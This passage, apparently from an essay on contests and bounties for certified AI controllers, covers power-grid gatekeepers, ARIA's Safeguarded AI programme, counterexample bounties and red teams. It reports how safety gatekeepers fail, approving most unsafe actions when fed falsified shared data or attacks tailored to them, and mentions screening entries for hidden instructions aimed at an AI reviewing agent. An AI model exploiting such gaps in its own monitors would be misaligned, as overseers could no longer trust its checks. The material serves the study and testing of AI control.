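$$\tfrac{1}{3} \cdot 2^{-(m-1)} + \tfrac{2}{3} \cdot 2^{-(m+1)} = 2^{-m}\left(\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\right) = 2^{-m}.$$

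A line that starts with 10 MW to spare therefore has a chance of at most $2^{-10}$, or about 0.001, of ever becoming overloaded. (This assumes that spare capacity can grow forever. On a real line it has a maximum, where $m$ can fall but not rise, and the certificate fails there. A checker would notice.)

*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant for systems that must reach a goal as well as stay safe. The score starts at 1 or less, is at least $\beta$ in unsafe states, and falls on average until the system reaches its goal. The probability that the system reaches the goal without entering an unsafe state is then at least $1 - 1/\beta$, or 99.9% for $\beta = 1{,}000$. This variant is attractive for a contest because a controller that stays still before reaching the goal can't have such a certificate.

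#### When the model is slightly wrong

Now suppose that in reality the average score can rise by up to $\delta$ per step. Over $T$ steps, the bound on the chance of failure becomes

$$V(x_0) + T\delta.$$

With $V(x_0) = 0.001$, $\delta = 0.0001$ and $T = 1{,}000$, the bound is $0.001 + 0.1 = 0.101$. The guaranteed limit on risk therefore rises from one in a thousand to about one in ten over 1,000 decisions, which takes about three and a half days if the gatekeeper makes one every five minutes. Keeping the added risk below 0.001 for a year at that rate would require $\delta$ to be below about $10^{-8}$.

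How pessimistic this bound is depends on the kind of error. If the line loses a megawatt with probability 0.33347 instead of 0.33333, $\delta$ is about 0.0001, but the true chance of an overload hardly changes from 0.001. This is because the error adds the full $\delta$ to the risk only when the line is almost full, whereas the bound adds it at every step. But if the model leaves out lightning that overloads the line with probability 0.0001 per step, the true chance of failure over 1,000 steps is almost 10%, close to the bound. Leaving out an event can therefore be much worse than getting a number slightly wrong, even when $\delta$ is the same.

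### What researchers can certify

For most systems nobody can write $V$ by hand, so researchers train a neural network to act as the certificate, often together with the controller. Checking that network is the bottleneck. Kong and colleagues divide the possible states into small cells and compute a worst case for each cell. With ten slices per variable, two variables give 100 cells, five give 100,000 and ten give 10 billion. They save work by splitting only the problematic cells, but the method is still practical only up to about five variables.

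They also have a method for at least ten variables, which checks random samples instead. The resulting guarantee is weaker. With high confidence, the conditions hold everywhere outside a small region, but nothing is known about the inside. A contest should score such guarantees separately, because the system may often visit even a small region.

Other groups have gone further with quadrotors (drones with four rotors). In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) trained a controller for a quadrotor with ten state variables in under ten minutes. They proved that its flight paths converge within a region, so the drone returns to its planned path after a disturbance. *Closing the Loop* (2026) includes a quadrotor with twelve state variables (position, speed, tilt and rotation) that has to reach a given altitude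 within 50 steps of 0.1 seconds each.

AI systems can also search for certificates directly. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), language models propose certificates, and automatic solvers or Lean check them. Organisers have to prepare their tasks carefully, as one of the paper's two-variable problems shows. In an earlier paper, the controller was supposed to hold the system at a target point, but the system would not have stayed there under the formula given. The problem had to be changed before anyone could certify the whole region around the target.

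*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* already covers part of this with a task on whether a neural controller keeps a quadrotor stable. To make the mathematics easier, the organisers accepted a version in which a small neural network stands in for the quadrotor's physics. Proofs in this task are about that network and do not establish how closely it matches a real quadrotor.

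Power grids are much larger. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) tested its method on six systems and describes large networks as a fundamental challenge because the computation needed for verification grows so quickly with the number of variables. Grid researchers mostly use safety shields, which check each action at runtime. The shield in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) simulates one step ahead and corrects any action that would break a limit. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) tested gatekeepers on a simulated local grid with 123 nodes and 26 solar installations.

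| Work | System | Size | What the guarantee or check covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues | Random systems, complete check | Up to 5 variables | Chance of reaching the goal safely |
| Kong and colleagues | Random systems, sampled check | At least 10 variables | The same, if the conditions also hold in a small unchecked region |
| Harapanahalli and colleagues | Quadrotor | 10 variables | Return to the planned path, within a verified region |
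| *Closing the Loop* | Quadrotor | 12 variables | Reaching an altitude within 50 steps |
| Rafy | Test grid | 14 nodes | One action at a time |
| Xia | Test grid | 123 nodes | One action at a time |

Shields can handle larger systems because they check one action in one state, while a certificate has to hold in every state. But shields check only one step ahead, so they can't rule out the situation in which the line starts at 95 MW and nobody can help in time. A gatekeeper that proves a property over a whole day on a 100-node grid would be an advance on all of these and a good target for the top prize.

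### A contest with a sealed simulator

The organisers would publish a world model, a specification and a list of the ways in which reality may differ from the model. They would keep secret the simulator that judges the entries, which departs from the published model. Entrants would submit a gatekeeper, its backup controller, a certificate and a stated limit on the chance of failure, such as 0.0001 per simulated day. Judging could go like this:

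1. A proof checker confirms that the certificate is valid under the published model, and that the stated limit still holds under every permitted departure from it.
2. The gatekeeper runs for many simulated days with departures from the published list, while an AI system supplied by the organisers proposes actions, some of them deliberately dangerous.
3. It then runs with departures that are not on the list. No guarantee applies here, and the score depends on whether the gatekeeper notices the problem and hands over to the backup controller in time.

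The list of permitted departures has to be in physical units, such as "lines may carry up to 10% less than their rating". Organisers can't announce a value of $\delta$ instead, because $\delta$ measures a rise in $V$ and each entrant has a different $V$. Entrants would have to prove how large $\delta$ can be for their own certificate, or write the permitted departures into the model from the start.

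Xia's experiment is a small precedent. One simulation stood in for the true grid, while the gatekeepers had only an operator's model of it, built from records that could be wrong. Xia gave every gatekeeper the same 1,654 requests, chosen to be close to the voltage limit, and counted both the unsafe requests it approved and the safe ones it refused. A contest needs both counts, and its model should differ from the true grid in ways that resemble mistakes operators really make, such as out-of-date records of how equipment is connected or set.

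The contest also needs a score for performance, or a gatekeeper that refuses every action could win. Let $J$ be the cost of running the simulated grid with the entry, $J_{\text{backup}}$ the cost with the organisers' own simple backup controller running alone, and $J_{\text{best}}$ the cost with the best known controller that has no guarantee. The score is

$$S = \frac{J_{\text{backup}} - J}{J_{\text{backup}} - J_{\text{best}}}.$$

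If these costs are £85,000, £100,000 and £80,000 a day, the entry scores 0.75. An entry that refuses everything and leaves a similar backup controller in charge scores about 0.

The rules should also count a refusal that comes too late as an approval. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a review of runtime checks for robots and other machines, distinguishes interventions that arrive before an action takes physical effect from those that arrive afterwards. Entrants learn about the sealed simulator from every result, so organisers should limit the number of trial runs and use new departures in the final.

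#### How many runs it takes

If a system fails in a fraction $p$ of runs, the chance that $N$ runs all succeed is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}.$$

If a system fails with probability $p$ on each independent run, the chance of seeing no failures in $N$ runs is about $e^{-pN}$, which is 5% when $pN = \ln 20 \approx 3$. Ruling out a failure rate above $p$ with 95% confidence therefore takes about $3/p$ runs without a failure. For $p = 0.0001$ that is 30,000 runs, which a sponsor can afford if each takes a minute of computing, but for $p = 10^{-9}$ it is three billion.

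Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that drives a million miles without needing help from its test driver, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. They add that even this might stop being true if people start to drive more aggressively around automated cars. At 95% confidence, the drive shows only that the rate is below three per million miles.

Trials therefore cannot replace a certificate when the stated chance of failure is tiny, but they can expose a false guarantee. Demanding zero failures would be unfair, because a system that fails at exactly its stated rate $p$ has only a 5% chance of completing $3/p$ runs without a failure. A better rule allows for some failures by chance. In 100,000 runs, a system with a true failure rate of 0.0001 fails about 10 times on average, and has less than a 1% chance of failing more than 18 times. A system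 with five times that rate fails about 50 times on average.

An entry that goes over the limit should lose the whole prize, and the entrant should lose a deposit. Otherwise somebody with a doubtful proof has nothing to lose by submitting it. Before keeping the deposit, the organisers have to confirm that the sealed simulator stayed within the published list, because the mistake could be theirs.

### Deciding what counts as harm

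Someone has to define harm in numbers before a checker can test for it. Some thresholds already exist for electricity. Xia follows an American standard in requiring the voltage at every point to stay between 95% and 105% of its nominal value, and counts anything above 105.5% as severe. Rafy also limits how much supply an action may cut off, with a separate limit for critical customers. These thresholds only approximate harm. A minute at 105.1% breaks the voltage limit but probably hurts nobody, while a short power cut can kill someone who depends on medical equipment at home.

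ARIA's 2024 thesis gives an example of a specification that deals with people directly. Write $H_v(\text{AI}, \omega)$ for "person $v$ comes to harm when the AI system is in control", where $\omega$ stands for all the chance events of the day. The requirement is

$$\Pr_\omega\big(\text{for some } v:\; H_v(\text{AI}, \omega) \text{ and not } H_v(\text{nothing}, \omega)\big) < 10^{-4}.$$

The chance that the AI system harms somebody who would have been fine if it had done nothing must be below one in 10,000. Organisers can measure this in a simulator, though not on a real grid, by running the same day twice, with and without the AI system's actions.

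Comparing the AI system with doing nothing makes the specification too strong in some cases and too weak in others. Suppose a storm is about to black out a whole city, and the AI system can save most of it by cutting off one district that would otherwise have kept its power. Grid operators do this sort of thing in emergencies, but the specification forbids it if anyone in that district is likely to come to harm. If the AI system instead lets the whole city go dark when a competent operator would have saved it, the specification counts no harm, because the same people would have lost power anyway. Comparing the AI system with the controller already in use would fix the second problem. Counting total harm on each side would fix the first, but would allow the AI system to harm a few people to spare many.

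The $10^{-4}$ figure also needs a time period. A gatekeeper that decides every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year, so a $10^{-4}$ chance of harm per decision would allow about ten harmful decisions a year. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a "societal risk curve", which sets how often per year society will tolerate accidents of each size, ideally after public deliberation.

Grid engineers can judge whether a voltage limit protects equipment, but they have no special authority to decide how many power cuts a town should accept. They may also favour specifications that are too strong. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) notes that grid operators have a duty to keep supply reliable and so take a worst-case approach to new devices. ARIA funded six teams to work on the social side of its programme, including one on combining people's differing safety preferences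 and one on public deliberation over AI specifications.

A contest could bring in both groups by testing specifications on examples, much as benchmarks for code do. The organisers would generate a few hundred simulated days, choose those on which plausible specifications disagree, and show them to a panel of engineers and residents. They would use the panel's verdicts to identify which specifications are too weak and which are too strong. The panel might disagree about many of the days, but the organisers would at least learn this before anyone has spent a year on a proof. The panel can't judge accidents that the simulator can't produce.

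### ARIA's attempt

ARIA came closer than anyone to running such a programme. Its February 2024 thesis describes a workflow in which AI models help scientists write a mathematical model of part of the world and help groups agree on a specification. Humans review every change. Another AI model searches for a proof, and a training loop adjusts a controller until one exists. A formally verified checker then determines whether the controller can be deployed.

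The thesis also had a strategic purpose. Rival developers might agree to keep their most powerful AI inside systems with guarantees if those systems could deliver more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI and a safe way to use superhuman AI was less than 15 years away. Showing that the method works and is profitable in a real industry was therefore central to the plan.

ARIA started the applications part with a call in August 2024. It wanted to fund about ten teams for a first phase, then two to four teams, which could include newcomers, for a second. First-phase teams had to learn what users needed and prepare a series of test problems from simple to complex, with specifications, data or simulators, and ways to evaluate controllers. The stretch goal was for an operator to be using a safeguarded AI system in practice by 2028. ARIA excluded verified software on the grounds that AI researchers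 already considered it possible and valuable.

Nine teams took part, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*. Two were at Oxford. One of these, SAGEflex, worked on coordinating millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries, and planned to produce safety specifications, test problems and a software platform. *ARIA SAGEflex*, the project's website, says network operators have not adopted this kind of AI coordination because it lacks safety guarantees. The other Oxford team planned ways to verify AI systems that run business processes. A team at the University of York set out to study, in simulated environments, how frontier AI models could work safely in automated cars.

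The results ARIA highlights come from SAILS, a team working on the supply of medicines. ARIA reports that SAILS interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chain processes and identified the most promising uses. In April 2026 the leader of SAGEflex and two colleagues published *GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026), a training method in which each device learns its own controller with the help of a physical model of the network. This training teaches devices to stay within the network's limits, but it doesn't prove that they always will.

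The second phase never took place. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a separate part of the programme, meant to train specialised AI models. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that AI was progressing faster than expected and that many of the capabilities they needed would probably soon arrive anyway. In a later notice, ARIA cancelled the second phase of physical applications and moved the main focus to cybersecurity, where it judged the need most urgent. It also now considered false its earlier assumption that dangerous AI models might not become openly available. In its revised thesis of May 2026, ARIA added that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

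The cancellation is weak evidence about whether gatekeepers work, because none of these reasons is that they failed, and the phase that would have tested them didn't happen. Most of the reasons also matter little for a contest with a narrower aim. A grid operator would still want a safe controller even if dangerous models were freely available elsewhere, and wouldn't need an international agreement to use it. Speed is the reason that should concern a sponsor. Dalrymple preferred information technology partly because feedback there is faster, and a contest that takes years to influence a real grid may come too late to matter for AI risk.

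If rapid progress in AI means that general-purpose models can now find certificates, a sponsor can skip the expense of training special ones and should spend the money on models of the physical systems, specifications and judging. The first-phase teams have already done some of this work. But under the terms of the call they own what they made, and ARIA asked only for a licence to use their data in non-commercial research, so another sponsor would need their permission.

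### Choosing a domain

ARIA's criteria for the applications are a sensible filter for a contest too. Scientists should already understand the system and be able to measure it. Small differences at the start shouldn't swamp every prediction, and there should be an existing controller to compare with. Applied to some of the candidates, the criteria suggest roughly this order, with the best models first:

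| Domain | What models describe well | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Small aircraft | How a rigid body moves | Gusts, worn or damaged parts |
| High-voltage grids | How power divides among lines | Sudden faults, changes in demand |
| Local grids | The same physics | Errors in records, and places with few sensors |
| Supply chains | Stocks and delivery times | What suppliers and customers will decide |
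| Automated driving | How the car moves | What other people on the road will do |
| Epidemics | How infection spreads in principle | Changes in behaviour, unreported cases |

Some of these placings are debatable, but models generally get worse as more depends on people's choices. The SAILS team needed dozens of interviews before it could model a supply chain, whereas modelling a transmission line doesn't require any.

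Small aircraft would make the best opening round, since researchers can already certify controllers for them. High-voltage grids are better for the main contest because they matter far more economically and much of what a contest needs already exists. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for AI grid control that follows an earlier series of contests called Learning to Run a Power Network and uses a simulation platform from RTE, the French grid operator. Gatekeepers also solve a practical problem for grid companies. According to the *Roadmap*, operators may be unable to verify every new controller individually, and manufacturers may not want to reveal how theirs work. A gatekeeper can work without those details. The organisers should use standard test grids, though, because a detailed model of a real one could help an attacker.

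### What a guarantee about a simulator is worth

A gatekeeper can win the contest and still fail on a real grid, because a guarantee about a simulator may not hold in the real world. The sealed simulator does not solve this, because the organisers write it, and anything they fail to imagine is missing from both versions.

One reply is to make the models conservative, so that they cover more than is likely to happen. A gatekeeper that assumes each line can carry 20% less than its rating is safe from errors of up to that size. But it would refuse to put 90 MW on the town's remaining line even when the line can carry 100 MW. The *Roadmap* notes that little is known about how much such safety filters would limit the services that batteries and similar devices provide to the grid. The performance score $S$ would measure part of this limitation, which is a good reason to run the contest.

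The other reply is runtime monitoring, in which the backup controller takes over when measurements no longer match the model's predictions. This works for errors that build up slowly, such as a line that gradually loses capacity. It helps much less with events missing from the model, such as a lightning strike, because the first sign of one may be the failure itself.

A gatekeeper also needs an independent source of data. Xia studied what happens when someone falsifies data that the AI system and the gatekeeper both rely on. A gatekeeper with standard checks for bad data approved 95% of unsafe requests because it used the same false data as the AI system. Xia then added voltage readings from a few meters that reported through a separate channel. Suppose the shared data put the voltage at 103.5% of nominal, and the requested action would raise it by 0.6 percentage points to 104.1%, which is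 within the 105% limit. If an independent meter shows 104.6%, the action would actually raise the voltage to about 105.2%, so the gatekeeper rejects it.

With this check, the gatekeeper approved only 3.1% of unsafe requests, but it also refused 22% of safe ones, all of them within 1% of the limit. Xia also compared two gatekeepers that used the same voltage readings differently, adjusting them to refuse equally many safe requests. The one that checked the voltage directly approved 8% of unsafe requests, while the one that mixed the readings into its overall estimate of the grid approved 32%. Even the improved gatekeeper approved 20% against attacks designed specifically for it.

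A simulated contest can't certify a gatekeeper for real use, but it can eliminate those that fail when a line rating is off by 20%, and Rafy's results suggest that many would. A sponsor who wants more could add a final stage in which the finalists run alongside a real control room for some months, receiving live measurements but controlling nothing. Operators would see which actions each gatekeeper would have allowed, and the organisers could count how often its model's predictions were wrong. Part of the prize should depend on that count, because it would be the only score in the contest that doesn't come from a simulator.

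## Paying people to break claimed guarantees

A simulator can only test for problems its organisers thought of. Sponsors can look for the rest by paying outsiders to find counterexamples to the guarantee. This works for almost any kind of guarantee and costs little to start. The hard parts are wording the guarantee so that the important failures count, and knowing what to conclude when nobody finds a counterexample.

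### What attackers find in proved systems

The attack on the AI-written version of zlib, described in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, is a good guide to what a bounty would turn up. The researcher deleted all the theorems and documentation before giving the code to an AI agent, in case knowing about the proofs made it give up early. The agent launched 16 fuzzers, which are programs that feed software huge numbers of altered inputs to detect crashes. It also wrote 48 attack files modelled on known weaknesses of zlib. After about 19 hours it had found four inputs that crashed the program and two faults, both outside the proved code.

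A ZIP archive of just 156 bytes can trigger either fault. The archive states how large each compressed file inside it is, and the program uses that number without checking it. To read $n$ bytes, Lean's runtime reserves $n + 24$ bytes of memory. But numbers on a 64-bit machine start again from zero at $2^{64}$, so for the largest possible $n$ the sum is

$$(2^{64} - 1) + 24 \equiv 23 \pmod{2^{64}}.$$

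The runtime reserves about 23 bytes and then allows a read of up to $2^{64} - 1$ bytes into that space, which is the buffer overflow. If the size stated in the archive is instead a few exabytes (billions of gigabytes), the sum doesn't wrap around, but the program tries to allocate more memory than the machine has and crashes. The ordinary unzip program first compares the stated size with the size of the archive. The AI-written archive reader had no such check, and nobody had proved any theorems about the reader.

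Older results look similar. In 2011, researchers tested CompCert, a verified C compiler, and found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes. Fonseca and colleagues found the same pattern in the distributed systems they studied in 2017.

So a bounty that covers only a theorem will probably go unclaimed even if the software is dangerous. The table shows which of the two zlib faults would have earned a reward under different claims, starting with the library's main theorem.

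| Claim that the bounty covers | Buffer overflow | Crash from lack of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Decompressing compressed data returns the original | No | No |
| No archive can make the program corrupt its memory | Yes | No |
| No archive can make the program corrupt its memory or crash | Yes | Yes |

Entrants who write their own claims will prefer the first row, but a sponsor should insist on something like the third. A claim's exact conditions also matter. One published version of the theorem covers only data smaller than a gigabyte, so a two-gigabyte file that came back damaged wouldn't be a counterexample.

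### What the rules have to settle

Besides a precise public claim, a bounty needs a threat model, which states where attackers start and what they may do. ARIA's 2026 cybersecurity call covers only attacks that consist of "sending bits through wires". It excludes phishing, badly configured systems, tampering by suppliers, and physical side channels such as power consumption. These exclusions are reasonable, since no proof about a program will stop its owner from giving away a password. But ARIA estimates that only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks doesn't depend on phishing, other social engineering or compromised suppliers. A system could survive every permitted attack and still leave its users exposed to the attacks that cause most of the financial losses, so the sponsor should publish the threat model next to the result.

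The challenge then needs a test that settles each submission. For software, this can be an input and a script that reproduce the failure on a fresh machine belonging to the organiser. Tools that detect memory errors can then check whether a reported overflow is real, so nobody has to judge the claim. Claims that a specification is too weak are harder to settle, because a machine can confirm that the specification allows some behaviour, but people have to decide whether that behaviour is bad. It would be sensible to send these claims to a panel, under separate rules, so that they don't delay the others.

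Submissions also need protection from theft. In *blockchain theorem bounties*, Fomin (2024) presented a scheme that automatically paid play money for Lean proofs. Another user soon asked whether someone who saw a winning proof in transit could submit it under their own name, and Fomin agreed that they probably could. The usual solution is for the finder to first register a cryptographic fingerprint of the finding, which proves who had it without showing what it is, and then reveal the finding itself.

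Mario Carneiro, who leads the lean4lean project, warned that as soon as there is money on a question, people think first about how to cheat, and recalled a bounty scheme for Coq proofs that closed because people broke it too often. A counterexample bounty is less vulnerable to cheating than a proof bounty, because its purpose is to find holes in the system. But people can still cheat by attacking the judging software instead of the system being tested.

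The organisers also need a price and a rule for duplicates. Paradigm, a cryptocurrency investment firm, has found a neat solution for duplicates.

### Spec Hunt

Solidity is the main language for programs on the Ethereum blockchain, where a small bug can let a stranger take users' money. Paradigm has a formal model of Solidity, written in Lean, that computes what should happen when a given function in a program is called. Any proof about a Solidity program that uses this model depends on the model being right. Paradigm's *About the Spec Hunt Challenge* invites people to show that it isn't, by finding a program for which the model's result differs from what happens when the program is compiled with the official Solidity compiler and run on the Ethereum Virtual Machine.

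Suppose, as an invented example, that the model rounds division down, so that −7 divided by 2 gives −4. Solidity rounds towards zero and gives −3. An entrant could submit a one-line program that divides two numbers, with a note in a fixed format naming the function to call and the inputs, −7 and 2. The organisers' software would build the call from this note, run it in both Solidity and the model, and compare the results exactly. The results include whether the call succeeded, its return value, any error data, the events it logged and what it left in storage. Here the return values would differ.

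Entrants may say what difference they expect, but only the measured difference counts. They don't write the code that runs the test, so they have little opportunity to tamper with it. Before the comparison, an automatic filter rejects programs that use excluded features, and a separate check looks for hidden instructions to the AI agent that reviews entries. If the difference is real, the agent finds the cause, writes a fix and merges it into the model, and the entrant gets a point.

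The fix also settles duplicates, without anyone having to argue about whether two programs show the same bug. The organisers process submissions one at a time and always test against the latest version of the model. Suppose a second entrant sends in a program that calculates interest on a loan and at some point divides −9 by 4. After the fix, both sides give −2, so the entrant gets nothing.

The rule depends on the scope of each fix, though. If the agent corrects division but overlooks the same mistake in the remainder operation, the next entrant earns a second point for what is arguably one bug. If it rewrites all the arithmetic, it may also remove an unrelated bug that someone else has submitted but not yet been credited for. This hardly matters in Spec Hunt, where the only prize is a point. When money is at stake, a person should check whether each fix is too narrow or too broad, and the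 AI agent that writes the fixes probably shouldn't also be the judge. A contest with frozen entries can still use the rule if the organisers keep a private patched copy of each entry.

#### Testing the specification itself

Spec Hunt scores a specification without requiring a proof. The model gives exactly one result for each call, so wherever it disagrees with the real system, it accepts a wrong result and rejects the right one. That makes it both too weak and too strong. The organisers don't need a hidden list of right answers, because the real system supplies the right answer for any program an entrant writes. This avoids most of the trouble with test suites, which contain only cases that somebody prepared.

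This requires a real system whose behaviour people accept as correct. People accept Ethereum's behaviour, even where it is odd, because that is how programs on it will in fact run. A property like "only the intended recipient can read this message" can't be run on a machine, so there is no output to compare. A new SSH server could be compared with existing ones, but they have bugs of their own. And if a Solidity program runs exactly as written and still loses its users' money, the comparison finds no error, because the model and the real system agree.

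The method works best when a proof relies on a formal description of something that already exists. DeepMind's proofs about Signal assume a description of the processor's instructions, which entrants could compare with a real processor. The SymCrypt proofs assume hand-written descriptions of some Rust library functions, which anyone could check by running the functions. Entrants could also compare a model of a quadrotor with recorded flights, but the rules would need a tolerance for gusts and measurement errors, and people would argue over its size.

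Paradigm's contest excludes inline assembly (low-level code embedded in a Solidity program) and anything that depends on gas, the fee that Ethereum charges for computation. The model doesn't cover these features, so it would be unfair to pay for disagreements about them. But attackers can still use them, and the contest provides no evidence about them however long it runs.

### What an unclaimed bounty shows

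Suppose that before the bounty opens, the chance that a system has a flaw is $r$. If there is one, each of $n$ people who search for it finds it with probability $p$, independently of the others. If nobody finds anything, the chance that there is a flaw falls to

$$\frac{r(1-p)^n}{r(1-p)^n + (1-r)}.$$

If $r = 50\%$, $p = 10\%$ and there are ten searchers, all ten would miss an existing flaw with probability $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. If none of them finds a flaw, the chance that one exists falls to $0.35/1.35$, or about 26%. It would take 28 independent searchers to bring that chance below 5%.

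However, searchers are unlikely to be independent. If all ten use the same AI model in the same way and miss the same things, they are no more useful than one searcher, and the chance of a flaw falls only to $0.9/1.9$, or about 47%. Real cases will be somewhere in between, but I expect many to be closer to 47% than to 26%, because most people will use one of a few leading models. A sponsor can improve on this by paying searchers to use different methods. It might give one searcher a grant to use fuzzers, another to read the specification, and a third to attack the compiler.

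The calculation also assumes that ten people searched, but with an open bounty nobody knows how many did. If there is a 50% chance that no one searched, the figure after a year with no reported break is 40%. Organisers could ask searchers to register and could pay a small fee for a documented search that found nothing. The fee would attract people who pretend to search, so it should depend on a log that others can check.

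Organisers can measure how good the searchers are by planting flaws. In a verified system, they would have to weaken the specification, or put a bug in the runtime or in an unverified part such as the archive reader, because changing the proved code to break it would make the proof fail. The real flaws are mostly in those places too. If the searchers together find nine of ten planted flaws, they might find a real one 90% of the time. An initial 50% chance of a real flaw would then fall to 9% if they reported nothing else. Ten is a small sample, and planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, but even a rough estimate is better than assuming a value for $p$.

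#### Setting the price

A searcher who cares only about money will search if the expected reward is more than the cost. In the example, a search that costs \$1,000 in model fees succeeds with probability $0.5 \times 0.1 = 5\%$, so the bounty has to be above \$20,000. After ten independent searches have failed, the next one has about a 2.6% chance of success, and the minimum bounty rises to roughly \$39,000. It has to be higher still if several people search at once, because only the first finder gets paid.

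A bounty with a fixed reward becomes less attractive the longer it goes unclaimed. The second year without a claim is weaker evidence that the guarantee holds than the first, because people may have stopped looking. Sponsors can raise the reward over time or wait for searching to become cheaper, which is happening quickly. ARIA mentions that in early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks.

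In the same 2024 discussion of theorem bounties, John Wargo suggested paying people who prove that a piece of code has no problematic inputs, or perhaps those who disprove it. Offering both rewards for the same formal claim would be a good use of a sponsor's money. The sponsor learns much more from a valid proof than from an unclaimed bounty. But the reward for disproof still has to cover the running program, or it will miss faults like the two in zlib.

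### Hiring the attackers

ARIA chose a different arrangement for its cybersecurity call of May 2026. It funds several "blue teams" to build verified software, and it planned to hire one central red team to attack all of it. The work runs in eight-week cycles. The blue teams spend six weeks building a component and proving that it meets a declared specification under a declared threat model. The red team then attacks for one week. In the last week, the blue teams study the red team's report and agree on a new target with ARIA.

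The red team can see everything during the six weeks of building, including how each team develops its proofs, so it sees more than almost any real attacker would and can prepare its attacks before the week begins. ARIA doesn't allow one organisation to both build and attack. It also didn't want ordinary penetration-testing firms with no real interest in formal methods. Applicants had to explain how they would look for gaps in specifications, bad assumptions about the trusted base, and failures that appear only when somebody installs the software.

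The red team must report failed attacks as well as successful ones, with material to reproduce every break. In the calculation above, a report of no breaks is therefore stronger evidence than an unclaimed open bounty, because ARIA will know how many attacks were tried and of what kind.

ARIA lists what it will consider when it judges a blue team:

- whether the component protects something important
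- how precise and complete the specification is
- how realistic the threat model is
- how strong the formal claim is, and how much of it a machine can check
- how clearly the team states what remains unproved
- how the system holds up against the red team and in security reviews
- whether AI made a substantial difference to what the team could do
- whether the result is practical to run and maintain
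- how likely people are to adopt it

These criteria cover the specification and the threat model, which few contests score, but they have no weights and no pass mark. This is fine for a grant programme, whose staff talk to the teams all the time. In a prize contest, a team that survived every attack and then lost because the judges doubted its "path to adoption" would have good reason to complain. A break also has milder consequences in ARIA's programme than in a contest. The blue team is supposed to learn from it and choose its next target accordingly, so it has less reason to hide weak points from the people watching it work.

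#### The projects so far

ARIA says it is funding eight cybersecurity projects, more than the three to six teams it had planned. According to its programme page, they include work on containing AI agents and protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The page does not name the teams or the red team, and it reports no results of attacks. It is early for results because projects were due to start on 1 September 2026, which puts the first week of attacks in mid-October and the second in the week of 8 December.

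The red team may have too many blue teams to cover. ARIA expected it to deal with three to five at once, each with different software and proof tools. If all eight projects build software, the red team will have the same single week to cover almost twice as many systems. More blue teams may join, since ARIA still accepts applications from them. The latest round closed on 31 October, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice, *ARIA*.

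#### The HACMS precedent

The main precedent is HACMS, a DARPA programme to protect vehicles from hackers with formal methods. ARIA describes it as proof that such systems can withstand intense attacks by red teams on real vehicles, among them a helicopter that carries a crew. (Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, was the first author of the 2017 paper on HACMS that ARIA cites.)

HACMS provides more realistic evidence than any benchmark, because the attackers faced working vehicles and could target anything the proofs had left out. Its results are weaker evidence about today's attackers, because they appeared in 2017, years before AI models could search for vulnerabilities. An attack that would have taken experts months then may now take a weekend. The formula for unclaimed bounties also applies when a red team fails, because the sponsor needs to know how often that team succeeds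 against systems that do have flaws. The most direct way to find out is to have the team attack an unverified version of the same system.

### Open bounty or hired team

An open bounty can attract people with skills that the organisers didn't know they needed, but the organisers can't decide where those people look. Most will choose the famous entries and the easy targets. In a contest with 40 entries, few people will spend a week on an obscure one, such as the control plane of a private network. A hired team attacks every entry on its list, but it has one set of habits and probably one favourite AI model, so it will miss the same kinds of flaw in every entry. This repeats the problem in the 47% case, unless the contract requires different methods or different people from cycle to cycle.

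A bounty looks cheaper than a hired team because the sponsor pays only for confirmed findings, but searchers will want rewards large enough to cover their failed searches. Someone also has to screen out bad reports, which AI makes very easy to write. In Spec Hunt, automatic filters reject ineligible programs and an AI agent tests the rest, which is practical only because a machine can run the test. A hired team costs the same whether it finds ten flaws or none. ARIA's red team budget of £2–3 million is roughly £45,000 per attack, assuming eight teams and seven cycles.

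Disputes are more likely with a bounty than with a red team on a fixed fee, because the bounty hunter is paid a known amount for each finding and so has a reason to fight over the exact wording of the claim. The entrant will contest a finding that could cost it a million dollars just as hard in either case, so a prize contest needs the same reproducible test whoever does the attacking.

Finders may also withhold a flaw while the bounty rises. Suppose a bounty is \$20,000 and will rise by \$1,000 next week. If there is a 2% chance that someone else reports the same flaw in the meantime, waiting is worth $0.98 \times 21{,}000 = 20{,}580$ dollars on average, so a patient finder waits. If the chance is 10%, waiting is worth only \$18,900, so reporting now is better. The bounty should therefore rise slowly. Widespread use of the same few AI models makes waiting riskier, because a flaw that one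 person finds with a model is likely to turn up soon in someone else's search. For software already in use, criminals may offer more than the sponsor does, so the sponsor should consider the disclosure rules when setting the bounty.

A hired team also has an incentive to delay reporting flaws. If it notices one in the second week of building, it gains by waiting until the attack week, when the finding will make its report look better. It could also save the finding for a cycle in which it has nothing else to show. Because ARIA pays the red team for cycles and accepted reports rather than for each flaw, the team has little financial reason to keep looking once it has enough for a decent report. A bonus for each planted flaw it finds would help, as would requiring the team to register a dated fingerprint of each finding on the day it makes it.

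Finally, an entrant could plant a flaw, tell a friend about it and share the bounty. The simplest way to prevent this is to take the bounty out of the entrant's own prize money, which the organisers are holding back anyway. An entrant who stands to win \$1 million would then gain nothing by helping a friend collect \$50,000 of it.

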